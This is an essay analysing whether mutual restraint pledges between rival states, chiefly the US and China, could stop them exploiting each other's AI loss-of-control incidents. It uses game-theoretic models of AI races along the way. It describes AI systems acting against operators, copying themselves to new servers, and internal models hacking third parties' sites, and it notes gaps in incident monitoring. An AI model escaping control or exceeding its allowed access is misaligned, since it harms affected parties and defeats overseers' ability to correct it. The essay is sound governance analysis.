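# Mutual restraint pledges between states during an AI control failure, and whether they can prevent a race toward less safe AI

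## What a restraint pledge would promise

A mutual restraint pledge is a promise between rival states not to take advantage when one of them loses control of an advanced AI system. If engineers do not know how far the system has spread, the safest response may be to shut down whole data centres and stop training its successors. A government that expects its rival to attack, steal or pull ahead during the shutdown has a reason to delay it and keep the failure secret. If the government believed its rival would hold back, it could act sooner.

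The obvious parties to a restraint pledge are the United States and China, which the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls "the world's two leading AI powers". The think tank's report also quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on pausing AI development: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Such beliefs can contribute to a safety race, in which each side cuts precautions because it expects the other to gain by cutting them.

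### What counts as a control failure

A control failure is an event in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. Most of the literature uses the term "loss of control", with different thresholds for what counts. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed the existing definitions and found no consensus that policymakers could use. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), is stricter, requiring that a system be outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

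The strict definition suits planning for catastrophes but would be a poor trigger for a pledge, because a rival's restraint would matter most in the first hours, when nobody knows whether the operators will regain control. The operators can, however, establish on the day whether they "cannot promptly stop or correct" the system.

Misuse differs from a control failure because the system is doing what a person wants when it causes harm. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list misuse and loss of control as separate dangers. In an ordinary malfunction, the system fails and its operators switch it off or repair it. China's emergency planners make a similar distinction. According to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, the AI emergencies that Chinese authorities have in mind include catastrophes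 worse than those ordinarily caused by software malfunctions.

An AI agent's break-in at a power company's network could be misuse, a malfunction or a control failure. It is misuse if a criminal told the agent to do it. It is a malfunction if the company had hired the agent to test the network and a wrong setting sent it to the wrong machines until staff cut it off a minute later. It is a control failure if the agent's operators never wanted the break-in and it continues after they try to revoke its access. The power company sees the same intrusion in all three cases. Such a break-in is plausible, since OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July 2026 that internal models had hacked third parties' sites.

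A pledge needs a rule about who declares the emergency. If the state in trouble decides, it could declare one falsely, or never declare it over, and keep its rival restrained for months. If the rival decides, it can call the event an ordinary fault and carry on. Before the two governments' talks in September 2026, China's state broadcaster asked in a post for a line between genuine security threats and mere technological competition. The Center for American Progress recommends starting with a narrow definition that both sides accept and widening it over time, but concedes that either side will always find ways to refuse a definition.

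### Four ways to exploit one

A restraint pledge is a state's promise not to exploit a rival's control failure, that is, not to use the failure to attack the rival, steal from it, overtake it or extract concessions from it. The pledge is mutual when both sides make it. The four acts differ considerably in how easily a pledge can be worded to forbid them and in whether anyone would notice a breach.

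Attack is the bluntest way for a rival to exploit a control failure. The failure ties up the people who normally defend a country's networks, and a rival could use those hours to break into military or financial systems or to strike data centres. For as long as the emergency lasts, a pledge would have to forbid physical attacks, new intrusions and the use of any access that the rival's spies had already gained. The case is harder if the rival fears the runaway system and wants to destroy it where it runs. Barnett and Scher describe a possible world in which states keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. A state with that policy might see a control failure as the occasion to strike, so it could not give a restraint pledge without changing the policy or adding an exception. The cleanest rule would let each state defend its own networks but act inside its rival's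 only with the rival's consent. A missile strike would be obvious, but the victim of a cyberattack during a control failure may not be able to tell whether a rival or its own runaway system did the damage.

Theft of an AI model can leave very little trace, because a thief can copy the model's weights, the very large set of numbers it consists of, and leave the original in place. The victim might find evidence in its access records months later, or never. A sudden improvement in the rival's models would prove little, because the rival's own researchers could have produced it. A pledge would have to cover the developer's training methods as well as the weights, since both are valuable. It would also have to cover a copy that the rival never stole. A system that spreads onto servers abroad may leave its weights in the rival's possession, and the pledge would need to oblige the rival to delete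 them without studying them first. Distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another, requires no break-in, and Washington already accuses Chinese companies of it in ordinary times, so the drafters would have to say whether the pledge covers it.

Overtaking is the hardest of the four to put into words, because the rival can do it simply by continuing to work while the other side has stopped. If the pledge requires the rival to stop as well, it becomes a pause. If it requires only that the rival not speed up, the parties need some measure of normal pace, perhaps a cap on the computing power used for training, set at the level of the week before. Private companies do much of the work, so a pledge that bound only governments would not restrain the companies most likely to overtake. The breach to fear is secret capability development by a party that has promised to hold still.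 Barnett and Scher think that states can probably see a good deal of each other's AI development as long as the most advanced training runs need many thousands of specialised chips, though they add that this could change. They also point out that mutual threats of sabotage require security weak enough for rival states to see into each other's projects, yet strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists and other non-state groups. A state that protects its laboratories against theft therefore makes it harder for others to check its promise not to race ahead.

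Extracting concessions takes no technical skill. A rival can offer help, silence or its own good behaviour in exchange for something like looser export controls on chips. A pledge would have to forbid attaching unrelated conditions to any of these. The state in trouble would always know of a breach, because it would receive the demand, but other countries might have only its word for it. The difficulty is defining extortion, because some conditions are necessary for the help being offered. For example, a government that asks for technical details before it sends engineers is asking for something the engineers need.

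Visible breaches, then, mostly do not change who leads in AI. A state concerned about its place in the race would worry most about theft and overtaking, which are the hardest breaches to police.

### Promises that resemble it

Companies already have several duties to notify authorities of incidents, and Zhang and colleagues give the deadlines. The EU's code allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California's SB 53 allows 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for safety incidents. A state takes a greater risk when it reports to a rival, because the report reveals exactly when the state is weak. Under the EU code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which reassures companies. A restraint pledge would offer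 states a similar kind of reassurance. Without it, rivals may not report incidents even if they have a duty to.

Unlike a restraint pledge, a duty to assist requires a state to act. The two can conflict because a rival's engineers cannot help contain a system without seeing how it works, and they could later use what they see.

A restraint pledge does not affect the speed of AI development until an emergency begins. By contrast, a general pause stops development on all sides, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Barnett and Scher favour a worldwide pause that lasts until the field has good reason to believe that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. Pacing, a milder policy, deliberately slows capability development so that safety work can keep up.

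A restraint pledge would require a state to leave its rival alone while the rival shuts down a dangerous AI system. This differs from a ban on certain systems, which places the duty on whoever has one. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes a 2023 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that includes Chinese and Western scientists, calling for "clear red lines that, if crossed, mandate immediate termination of an AI system".

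A confidence-building measure is more modest than any of these. It is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or a notification rule, that reduces misreading between rivals without limiting their forces. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on one, a channel for reporting AI incidents. Item 7 of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) announces the channel and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the White House's passage on AI beside the Chinese one, and the two are nearly identical. Neither passage includes a promise not to exploit AI incidents.

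### Why rivals might not hold back

Four ideas from the study of conflict recur in arguments about such pledges. The first is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. The second is the stag hunt, or trust dilemma, in which each side does best by cooperating if the other does too. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers the stag, but a hunter who waits for it while the other chases a hare goes home with nothing.

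Suppose two states must each decide, before any emergency, whether they will hold back or exploit the situation whenever the other has a control failure. Neither knows which will fail first. The points below are invented, and higher numbers are better for State A.

| Policies | State A's points in a prisoner's dilemma | State A's points in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| A exploits, B holds back | 4 | 3 |
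| Both exploit | 2 | 2 |
| A holds back, B exploits | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, State A does better by exploiting whether B holds back (4 beats 3) or exploits (2 beats 0), so a promise with no penalty behind it doesn't change A's best choice. In the stag hunt, A does best by matching B, so its choice depends on the probability *p* it assigns to B holding back. Holding back earns A an average of 4*p* points, and exploiting earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is above two thirds. In this game, a promise can work without a penalty if it makes each side more than two-thirds confident that the other will hold back.

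The two columns differ only in whether successful exploitation beats mutual restraint, and whether it does for AI is disputed. A state that steals a runaway model acquires one that its makers could not control. A state that attacks the defenders may disable the only people able to stop a system that could spread to the attacker's own networks next. On the other hand, a few undisturbed months of research might be very valuable. The Center for American Progress argues that serious talks on pacing don't require mutual trust, only that both sides understand how severe the danger is. That understanding may be enough to start talks, but it is not enough for restraint, even in the stag hunt, because two governments can agree entirely about the danger and still each doubt that the other will hold back.

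The security dilemma explains some of that doubt. Steps that one state takes to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind, and both end up less safe. In a control failure, a government might disconnect its networks from the outside world and put its cyber forces on alert. Its rival would see steps that also make sense before an attack. Hotlines exist partly for such moments, but a message helps only if the other side believes it.

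A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines a related case, in which the United States has AI powerful enough to override other countries' sovereignty and wants to assure them that it will not. One option is to write respect for that sovereignty into the specification that governs how an AI system behaves. The paper acknowledges that current training methods sometimes fail to produce the intended behaviour, and that the technical tools for countries to check claims about each other's AI systems still have unsolved problems. It also suggests that an agreement among several countries may make stronger mechanisms available than one country could manage alone, which is a reason to make a pledge mutual.

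### Two separate questions

Whether a state would keep its pledge during the emergency is a separate question from whether the pledge would reduce corner-cutting before and after it.

Both states could keep the pledge and still cut corners on safety, because most of the pressure to hurry comes from everyday competition for customers and military advantage, which the pledge does not cover. A pledge that would collapse during an actual control failure could still do good for years beforehand if both sides believed in it and were therefore more willing to stop a system that worried them. That belief could also do harm, because a government that expects its rival to hold back after an accident has a little less to fear from having one, and may let its laboratories take risks it would otherwise have forbidden.

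## When it pays a state to hold back: the strategic argument

Whether a state would keep a restraint pledge during a rival's emergency depends largely on what it stands to gain by breaking it. Suppose State B loses control of an AI system and State A finds out. Let *g* be A's gain from exploitation, perhaps a stolen model or a few months' lead. Exploitation may also worsen B's emergency and so raise the chance that the harm spreads to A. Let Δ*p* be that increase and *L* the loss A would suffer. Finally, let *R* be the value to A of B's future reciprocity, meaning the restraint B would show in A's own emergencies if A held back now. A does better to hold back if

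*g* < Δ*p* × *L* + *R*

The table works through three illustrative cases in which *g* is 10 and *L* is 1,000.

| Δ*p* | Δ*p* × *L* | *R* | A's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20 | 0 | Hold back |
| 0.005 | 5 | 0 | Exploit |
| 0.005 | 5 | 6 | Hold back |

If *R* is zero, A holds back only when exploitation adds more than one percentage point to the danger. If exploitation adds half a percentage point (Δ*p* = 0.005), A holds back only when *R* exceeds 5.

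### Which dangers count

In deciding whether to hold back, A should count only the danger it would add by not doing so. If the runaway system has a 30% chance of reaching A's networks whatever A does, that 30% gives A no reason to hold back. This distinction tends to be missing from arguments based on shared danger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. A commentary in China Daily in November 2025 made a similar point about AI failures that cross borders, adding that a major one would invite a global backlash and sweeping restrictions on both countries. These are good reasons for A to hope that B never has a control failure, but they don't settle what A should do once B has one.

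Some kinds of exploitation add more danger than others. An attack probably adds the most, because B's engineers have to fight off A's hackers while the system copies itself to new servers. Theft adds some if A then runs the stolen model without knowing what went wrong with it. Haggling over concessions wastes hours that B may need. Overtaking adds very little, unless B sees A pulling ahead and restarts its systems too soon. Fear of spreading harm therefore discourages overtaking least, and the case for restraint there rests mostly on *R*.

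*R* is the product of three guesses. Suppose A thinks it has a 20% chance of a control failure in the next few years, that it would lose 50 if B exploited that failure, and that holding back now raises the chance of B's restraint by 50 percentage points. *R* is then 0.2 × 50 × 0.5, or 5. A state that expects to stay far ahead permanently will put *R* near zero, while one that expects its rival to catch up should put it higher. China Books Review's *Before parity* argues that the United States has a short time to shape norms before China matches it, and should not rush to exploit a lead that is probably temporary.

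A state can also benefit from restraint when *R* is zero. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* gives the example of 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, but each already had its own reasons for the policy and did not make it conditional on the other's. A state is in the same position if Δ*p* × *L* alone exceeds *g*, and its pledge mainly gives the rival accurate information about its interests.

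### Doubt about what has happened

A may suspect that B has staged the emergency so that A will hold back while B secretly advances. If A puts the chance of this at one half, the expected danger halves, falling from 20 to 10 in the first row of the table. A then no longer has a reason to prefer restraint, and if its suspicion is any stronger, it exploits.

That sum fits overtaking, where A benefits from carrying on whether or not B is honest. If B has stopped, A pulls ahead, and if B hasn't, A avoids falling behind. For attack and theft, doubt also reduces the expected gain, because a state that is only pretending to have lost control can still defend itself. Suppose Δ*p* = 0.005 and *R* = 3. When A is sure that the failure is real, it compares a gain of 10 with losses of 8 and attacks. When A thinks there is a 50% chance that the failure is real, the expected gain falls to 5 and the expected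 danger to 2.5. A would still forfeit the whole of *R* by attacking, so its expected losses are 5.5 and it holds back. Doubt therefore makes A less willing to refrain from overtaking, though it may make A more willing to refrain from attack.

Uncertainty about how far the failure will spread works differently, because only the average added danger matters. A government that plans around the most likely outcome will therefore exploit too often. Suppose A gives a 90% chance that exploitation adds no danger and a 10% chance that it adds 15 percentage points. The average is 1.5 percentage points, which makes the expected loss 15, so A should hold back even though it thinks exploitation is very probably harmless.

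Governments would have poor evidence for this estimate. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two incidents that it reported, and Anthropic's first scan for incidents missed one of four. Those companies had access to their own records, and a foreign government would have much less information. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) examines how analysts might detect a loss of control from public sources such as users' transcripts, and concludes that such methods cannot replace regulators' access to systems and to non-public data. A therefore depends heavily on B for the facts that decide its choice.

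### The disclosure problem

B has a reason to keep those facts to itself because it fears being exploited. If B stays silent, A cannot protect its own networks or offer help, and the AI system has more time to spread.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that incident reporting may work better when everyone reporting wants to reduce the risk, or when the law gives them a safe harbour. A control failure only partly meets the first condition, because both states want to stop the system from spreading but their interests conflict over the weakness it exposes. A credible restraint pledge would act as the safe harbour, which may be its greatest benefit.

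A pledge of restraint could be worth giving even for a state that would be tempted to break it. In the earlier case with Δ*p* = 0.005 and *R* = 0, exploitation nets A 5. If B hides its failures and A discovers three in ten of them, A gains an average of 1.5 per failure. Now suppose B believes A's pledge and reports every failure, and that a prompt warning cuts the chance of harm reaching A by half a percentage point. That warning is worth 5 to A in each of the seven in ten cases it would otherwise have missed, or 3.5 per failure on average, so A does better by pledging. But whenever B reports a failure, A would still gain 5 by breaking its word, and B knows this. A therefore has an interest in making its own promise hard to break.

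Aviation offers a partial model. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which discusses incident reporting for AI agents, cites an EU regulation that combines mandatory and voluntary reporting of air-safety incidents with non-punitive treatment and the removal of identifying details. By contrast, worries about exposing intellectual property have led to under-reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention. Removing names would not help two rival states, since each would know who had sent the report, but they could adopt non-punitive treatment.

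Even a willing B has to decide how much to reveal. In arms control, monitoring has to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state, an obstacle that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identified and that Katzke and Futerman (2024) discuss in *The Manhattan Trap*. Reporting a control failure poses the same problem. To prove that the emergency is real, B might have to show where the system is running and which defences it got past, which an intruder would also want to know. An announcement without evidence would reveal less but could be a trick. B could instead use its conduct as evidence, for example by powering down its largest training clusters. That would be expensive, and a state that was only pretending would want to keep them running.

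Other proposals would make failures easier to report or harder to hide. Brookings suggests regular exchanges between the two governments, with a commitment to make unscheduled contact in urgent cases. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would give insiders confidential and optionally anonymous channels to an international body, forbid retaliation against them and void any non-disclosure contract that prevented them from reporting. This could expose failures that a government had decided to hide. If an engineer warned a rival state without such a treaty, that government would probably treat the engineer as a spy.

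### The case that restraint serves self-interest

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. Those assumptions are that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and care above all about survival. If both hold, they argue, a rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack it. The developer could also lose control of a system stronger than any army, or the few people who did control it could overpower their own country's institutions. They conclude that these dangers would lead both states to prefer holding back together, which makes the situation a trust dilemma (the stag hunt of the previous section) rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

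In their sample payoffs, mutual cooperation is worth 10 to each state and mutual defection 1. A state that defects alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual way, swaps the 2 and the 0, but the text makes the intended order clear.) With these payoffs, cooperation is the better choice whenever a state thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will cooperate, compared with two thirds in the earlier stag hunt. This is why they claim that verification can be "far from perfect" and still work. The threshold is so low because they make mutual cooperation five times as valuable as defecting alone. A government that rated its prospects in a race more highly would need to be more confident that its rival would cooperate.

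Restraint can also fail. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. If it regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control, it builds, because 20% is the larger risk. A real control failure in China would be evidence that such systems are harder to control than Washington had thought, so the 10% should rise. The 20% should fall while China's project is shut down. The argument against overtaking is therefore strongest just after a rival's failure, provided the failure is real and the rival doesn't quietly resume.

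Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put the choice into a formal model. Two states each race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. A racing state gains speed, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. *C* is the cost of catastrophe, measured in safe wins. If the rival pauses, a state does better to pause once *C* reaches

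*W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−*k*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1

If the rival races, the threshold is

*sW*/(1 − *s*) × (e^*k* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1

*s* is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85), and *P* is the state's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. The advantage from racing is *k* = (1 − *s*)/σ, where σ is uncertainty about the technology. With a winner-takes-all prize (*W* = 1) and σ = 0.1, the formulas give the following thresholds. The lead of 0.3 on the model's capability scale gives the leader a *P* of about 0.95.

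| State | Lowest *C* at which pausing pays if the rival pauses | Lowest *C* at which pausing pays if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equals | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader, 0.3 ahead | Pauses at any cost | Pauses at any cost |
| Laggard, 0.3 behind | 3.9 | 17.8 |

When States A and B are equals, B may have to decide whether to shut down an AI system that worries it. If B expects A to race on, it shuts down only if it thinks a catastrophe is at least 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. If B believes A will stop too, the threshold falls to 1.6. Between those thresholds, B shuts down if it believes A's promise not to overtake it, and otherwise does not.

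The bottom row is less encouraging. The state with the most advanced systems is perhaps the most likely to suffer the first serious control failure, and the laggard would then have to choose whether to exploit it. In the table, if the leader has paused, the laggard keeps racing unless *C* is at least 3.9. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

The model has the states choose only once, which leaves out future reciprocity, and it assumes they know *C*, which real governments would have to guess. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a self-interested pause currently looks limited, but argue that it is growing because people increasingly fear a loss of control. Their evidence is open letters, opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes. This shows that concern has risen, but not whether a government would put *C* at 1, 4 or 18.

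Some officials might reason differently. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that a government might accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than lag behind a rival, much as the slogan "Better dead than Red" treated defeat as worse than nuclear war. For such a government, *g* is nearly as large as *L*, and a small Δ*p* will not restrain it.

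Rendall and colleagues also suggest that a state which finds a way to make AI safer can share it with its rivals, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks against the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A could do this without giving up much, even if it trusted B very little, and during a control failure such help could reduce the danger to both states.

### When rivals threaten sabotage instead

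*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts forward the main alternative to a restraint pledge, a regime of mutual sabotage threats that it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Escalation would run from espionage through cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The paper denies that it is calling for attacks. As in nuclear deterrence, the threat is supposed to make carrying it out unnecessary.

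MAIM and a restraint pledge conflict over how a state should respond to a rival's control failure. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat a rival's loss of control as a danger to everyone's survival, and so as a reason for sabotage. In the formula, these are cases where Δ*p* is negative, because an attack would make A safer by stopping the system. Fear of spreading harm is then a reason to attack. They also think it implausible that reciprocal restraint would keep states from dangerous projects.

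MAIM's stability depends on visibility and the capacity for sabotage, and Barnett and Scher think states could deliberately increase both. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are less hopeful. They argue that deterrence works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it, and that there may always be someone who hasn't been informed. They also expect better chips and algorithms to make the regime temporary. But they accept that deterrence could give safety research more time, and that a race carries its own risk of escalation.

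Rendall and colleagues doubt that the sabotage would succeed. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and strikes on data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. Still, they think a state might take that risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, which is also when a loss of control would be most frightening.

MAIM makes the disclosure problem worse. If the penalty for losing control of an AI system is sabotage, a government that reports a failure risks being sabotaged, so it hides the failure. Its rivals then lose some of the visibility that deterrence depends on. MAIM and restraint pledges could coexist if states threatened only projects that continue after a failure and promised immunity to a state that stops and reports. Competition authorities offer a similar bargain to companies that confess to a cartel. The threatening state would have to recognise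 a genuine shutdown and refrain from sabotage.

### A containment exception

Whether a pledge should let A act against a runaway system inside B can depend on whether B has agreed to the operation. In another illustrative case, the system has a 3% chance of doing A 1,000 units of harm if left alone, and A could cut that chance to 1% by disabling some of B's servers. This would reduce A's expected harm by 20. But suppose there is also a 1% chance that B mistakes the operation for the start of a war that would do A 3,000 units of harm. That adds an expected harm of 30, so A should stay out. If B has agreed to the operation, most of the risk of war disappears and A should go ahead.

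This supports the rule that a state should act inside its rival's networks only with consent. The rule is also fairly easy to apply, because both sides can usually check where a server is. Patell and Guest similarly point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a weapon meant to fire only after an enemy attack has to solve a hard classification problem, while one meant to stay out of a certain area only has to know where it is.

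The hard case arises when harm is already reaching A and B's government refuses help or cannot be reached. A pledge that forbade A to defend itself in that situation would probably not hold. A pledge with a narrow exception for self-defense is safer than one that does not address the case, because the exception can set conditions, although A will be tempted to use it as a pretext.

Several things could help B, and other countries, to tell containment from attack:

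- **The target.** Containment is aimed at the machines running the system. A has no need to touch B's military networks, its backups or its other models.
- **What A takes.** Stopping a model does not require a copy of its weights. Hackers who can shut down a machine can often copy from it too, so records of outgoing data matter.
- **Notice.** A should tell B what it is doing, at the latest as it begins. This may expose a secret way into B's networks and so cost A future access, which is what makes it good evidence.
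- **Reversibility.** Cutting a connection leaves B able to recover. Wiping its research does not.

This evidence would be incomplete during the emergency, but inspectors could fill in some of the gaps later. The draft treaty on superintelligence allows challenge inspections at suspect sites when there is credible information about dangerous AI activity, and a restraint pledge could allow similar inspections of A's side of the operation.

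The two states could also prepare the means of containment together. *Superintelligence Strategy* raises the possibility of joint off-switches, so A would not have to break in. But these switches could also shut down a healthy industry, so B would want a veto over their use. B's government could then still refuse to allow containment.

### Making restraint believable

Even if A decides to promise restraint, B still has to believe the promise. Patell and Guest see two obstacles to being believed for a United States that AI has made dominant. First, power shifts, so the penalty for breaking a promise may look large today but trivial beside what a dominant state could take. Second, intentions change, because leaders leave office, and those in power may want more once they can take it.

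In Patell and Guest's model of a public promise, State A is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival cannot tell which. A accepts a penalty *m* that it incurs only if it later uses its power. The rival then decides whether to start a preventive war, and if it does not, A becomes dominant. Dominance is worth *V* to an aggressive A, so the promise holds it back only if *m* is at least *V*. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a country's reputation could be that large. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary when their own country gains, and a dominant state needs others' goodwill less.

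The penalty can be smaller in a control failure, because it only has to cover the part of *g* that Δ*p* × *L* and *R* do not cover. This remainder is 5 in the second row of the first table. If the prize is world dominance, the remainder is far larger than any likely penalty. Katzke and Futerman similarly think no realistic commitment can outweigh a state's survival, and they put their hopes in verification.

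Patell and Guest find some other signals weaker still. A government could spend money to show its good intentions, all at once or in instalments. But if the amount doesn't depend on how it behaves later, an aggressive state has just as much reason to spend the money and wait for its chance. Private assurances are easy to give, so they prove little, though regular diplomacy may reveal that a government's aims are changing.

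Patell and Guest also consider domestic measures, such as appointing officials with a record of restraint and giving Congress more say over a first strike. Tightening the rules for reporting covert actions is directly relevant to control failures, because a state would probably exploit one in secret. US law generally requires the president to notify the congressional intelligence committees of a covert action, but exceptions could keep most of their members uninformed indefinitely. Narrowing those exceptions would give more people a chance to object. Patell and Guest think any one of these measures would probably be inadequate, but several together might be enough.

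They see more promise in costs that a state recovers by keeping its word. The United States could house a large stock of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. It is hard to say how many chips would be enough, and a sufficiently powerful state might take them back by force.

More speculatively, a state could make the forbidden act impossible for itself, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Even if training could make such refusals reliable, rivals would need to be confident that the state had no secret systems without the restriction. A state could also arrange for some of its own important assets to lock automatically if there were credible evidence that it had broken its pledge. Patell and Guest warn that false evidence could trigger the lock. The danger would be acute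 in a control failure, since the runaway system might itself make an innocent state look guilty.

Their conclusions are more hopeful when rivals are unsure that the United States will become dominant or would abuse its position. Reassurance then only has to reduce rivals' fear to below the level that would lead them to war. A restraint pledge has the further advantage that each emergency ends. One difficulty with leaving assets in another country's hands is deciding when to return them, because a state could wait to get them back and then break its promise. Under a restraint pledge, A could hand over control of its chips when B reports a failure and regain it once B's systems are safely running again.

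## Formal models of races in which safety costs speed

A race toward less safe AI begins long before anyone loses control of a system. Researchers have modelled such races mathematically since at least 2013, usually by assuming that precautions slow a developer down. The results follow from assumptions about prizes, dangers and rivalry. The models contain no observations of real AI projects, and their percentages are not forecasts.

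### Skill against caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Suppose Team A has a capability of 0.9 and chooses a safety level of 0.6, while Team B has a capability of 0.7 and chooses 0.2. B wins by 0.5 to 0.3, although A is more capable. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so B's victory carries an 80% chance of disaster.

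A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. The teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is large, teams tend to differ so much in capability that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins.

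Suppose none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, even its own. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth *e* times the safety level. The same cut costs the team ε/*n*, because it would have won one time in *n* anyway and would now win with a more dangerous system. The gain and the cost balance when

safety = μ/(*e* × *n*)

or at total safety if that fraction is above 1. With μ = 1.5 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose 0.75 and five teams each choose 0.3. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ still at 1.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

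| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can tell when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate. When all capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety level at its lead over the next team divided by *e*, so it takes few precautions when its lead is narrow.

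Adding teams increases the danger in every case in the table, but Armstrong and colleagues find an exception when μ is high and teams know only their own capability. In that case weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a more recent model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also links a more fragmented industry to more spending on speed.

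A restraint pledge fits this model best as a reduction in enmity. If the winner has promised not to attack the loser or extract concessions from it, teams have less to fear from losing. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, halving the enmity *e* cuts the risk of disaster from 52% to 30%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. They also mention agreements to take more precautions than competition would produce, but nothing in the model enforces such an agreement. Each team would do better by cutting its own safety a little while the others kept their word.

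### A race of many rounds

Those teams choose their safety level once. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, spread the choice over *W* rounds of development (*W* no longer stands for the winner's advantage). Whoever finishes first wins a prize *B*, which is shared if developers tie. In each round, a developer that plays safe pays a cost *c* and moves one step, while one that plays unsafe pays nothing and moves *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. The developers also divide an income *b* each round in proportion to their speed. A developer that always plays unsafe has a probability *p*ᵣ of a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

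Take *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5, *W* = 100, *B* = 10,000 and *p*ᵣ = 0.6, and leave out the model's optional inspections. Two safe developers share the prize, which is worth 50 a round to each, and add half the income less the cost of safety, for a total of 51. An unsafe developer facing a safe one finishes in two thirds of the time and takes the whole prize. That is worth 150 a round, plus 2.4 in income, but the developer has only a 40% chance of keeping it, so its average is 61.0. The full set of average payoffs per round is:

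| Own play | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 51.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 61.0 | 30.8 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two unsafe developers get 30.8 each when they could have had 51.

For short races with a large prize, Han and colleagues find that two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when *p*ᵣ is above 1 − 1/*s*, or 0.33 when *s* is 1.5. Without regulation, safe play spreads through a population only when *p*ᵣ is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 0.78 for the same *s*. Between these thresholds, developers would all be better off safe but end up unsafe. With five developers in each race, the upper threshold rises to 0.94, because a single unsafe developer can take the prize from the rest.

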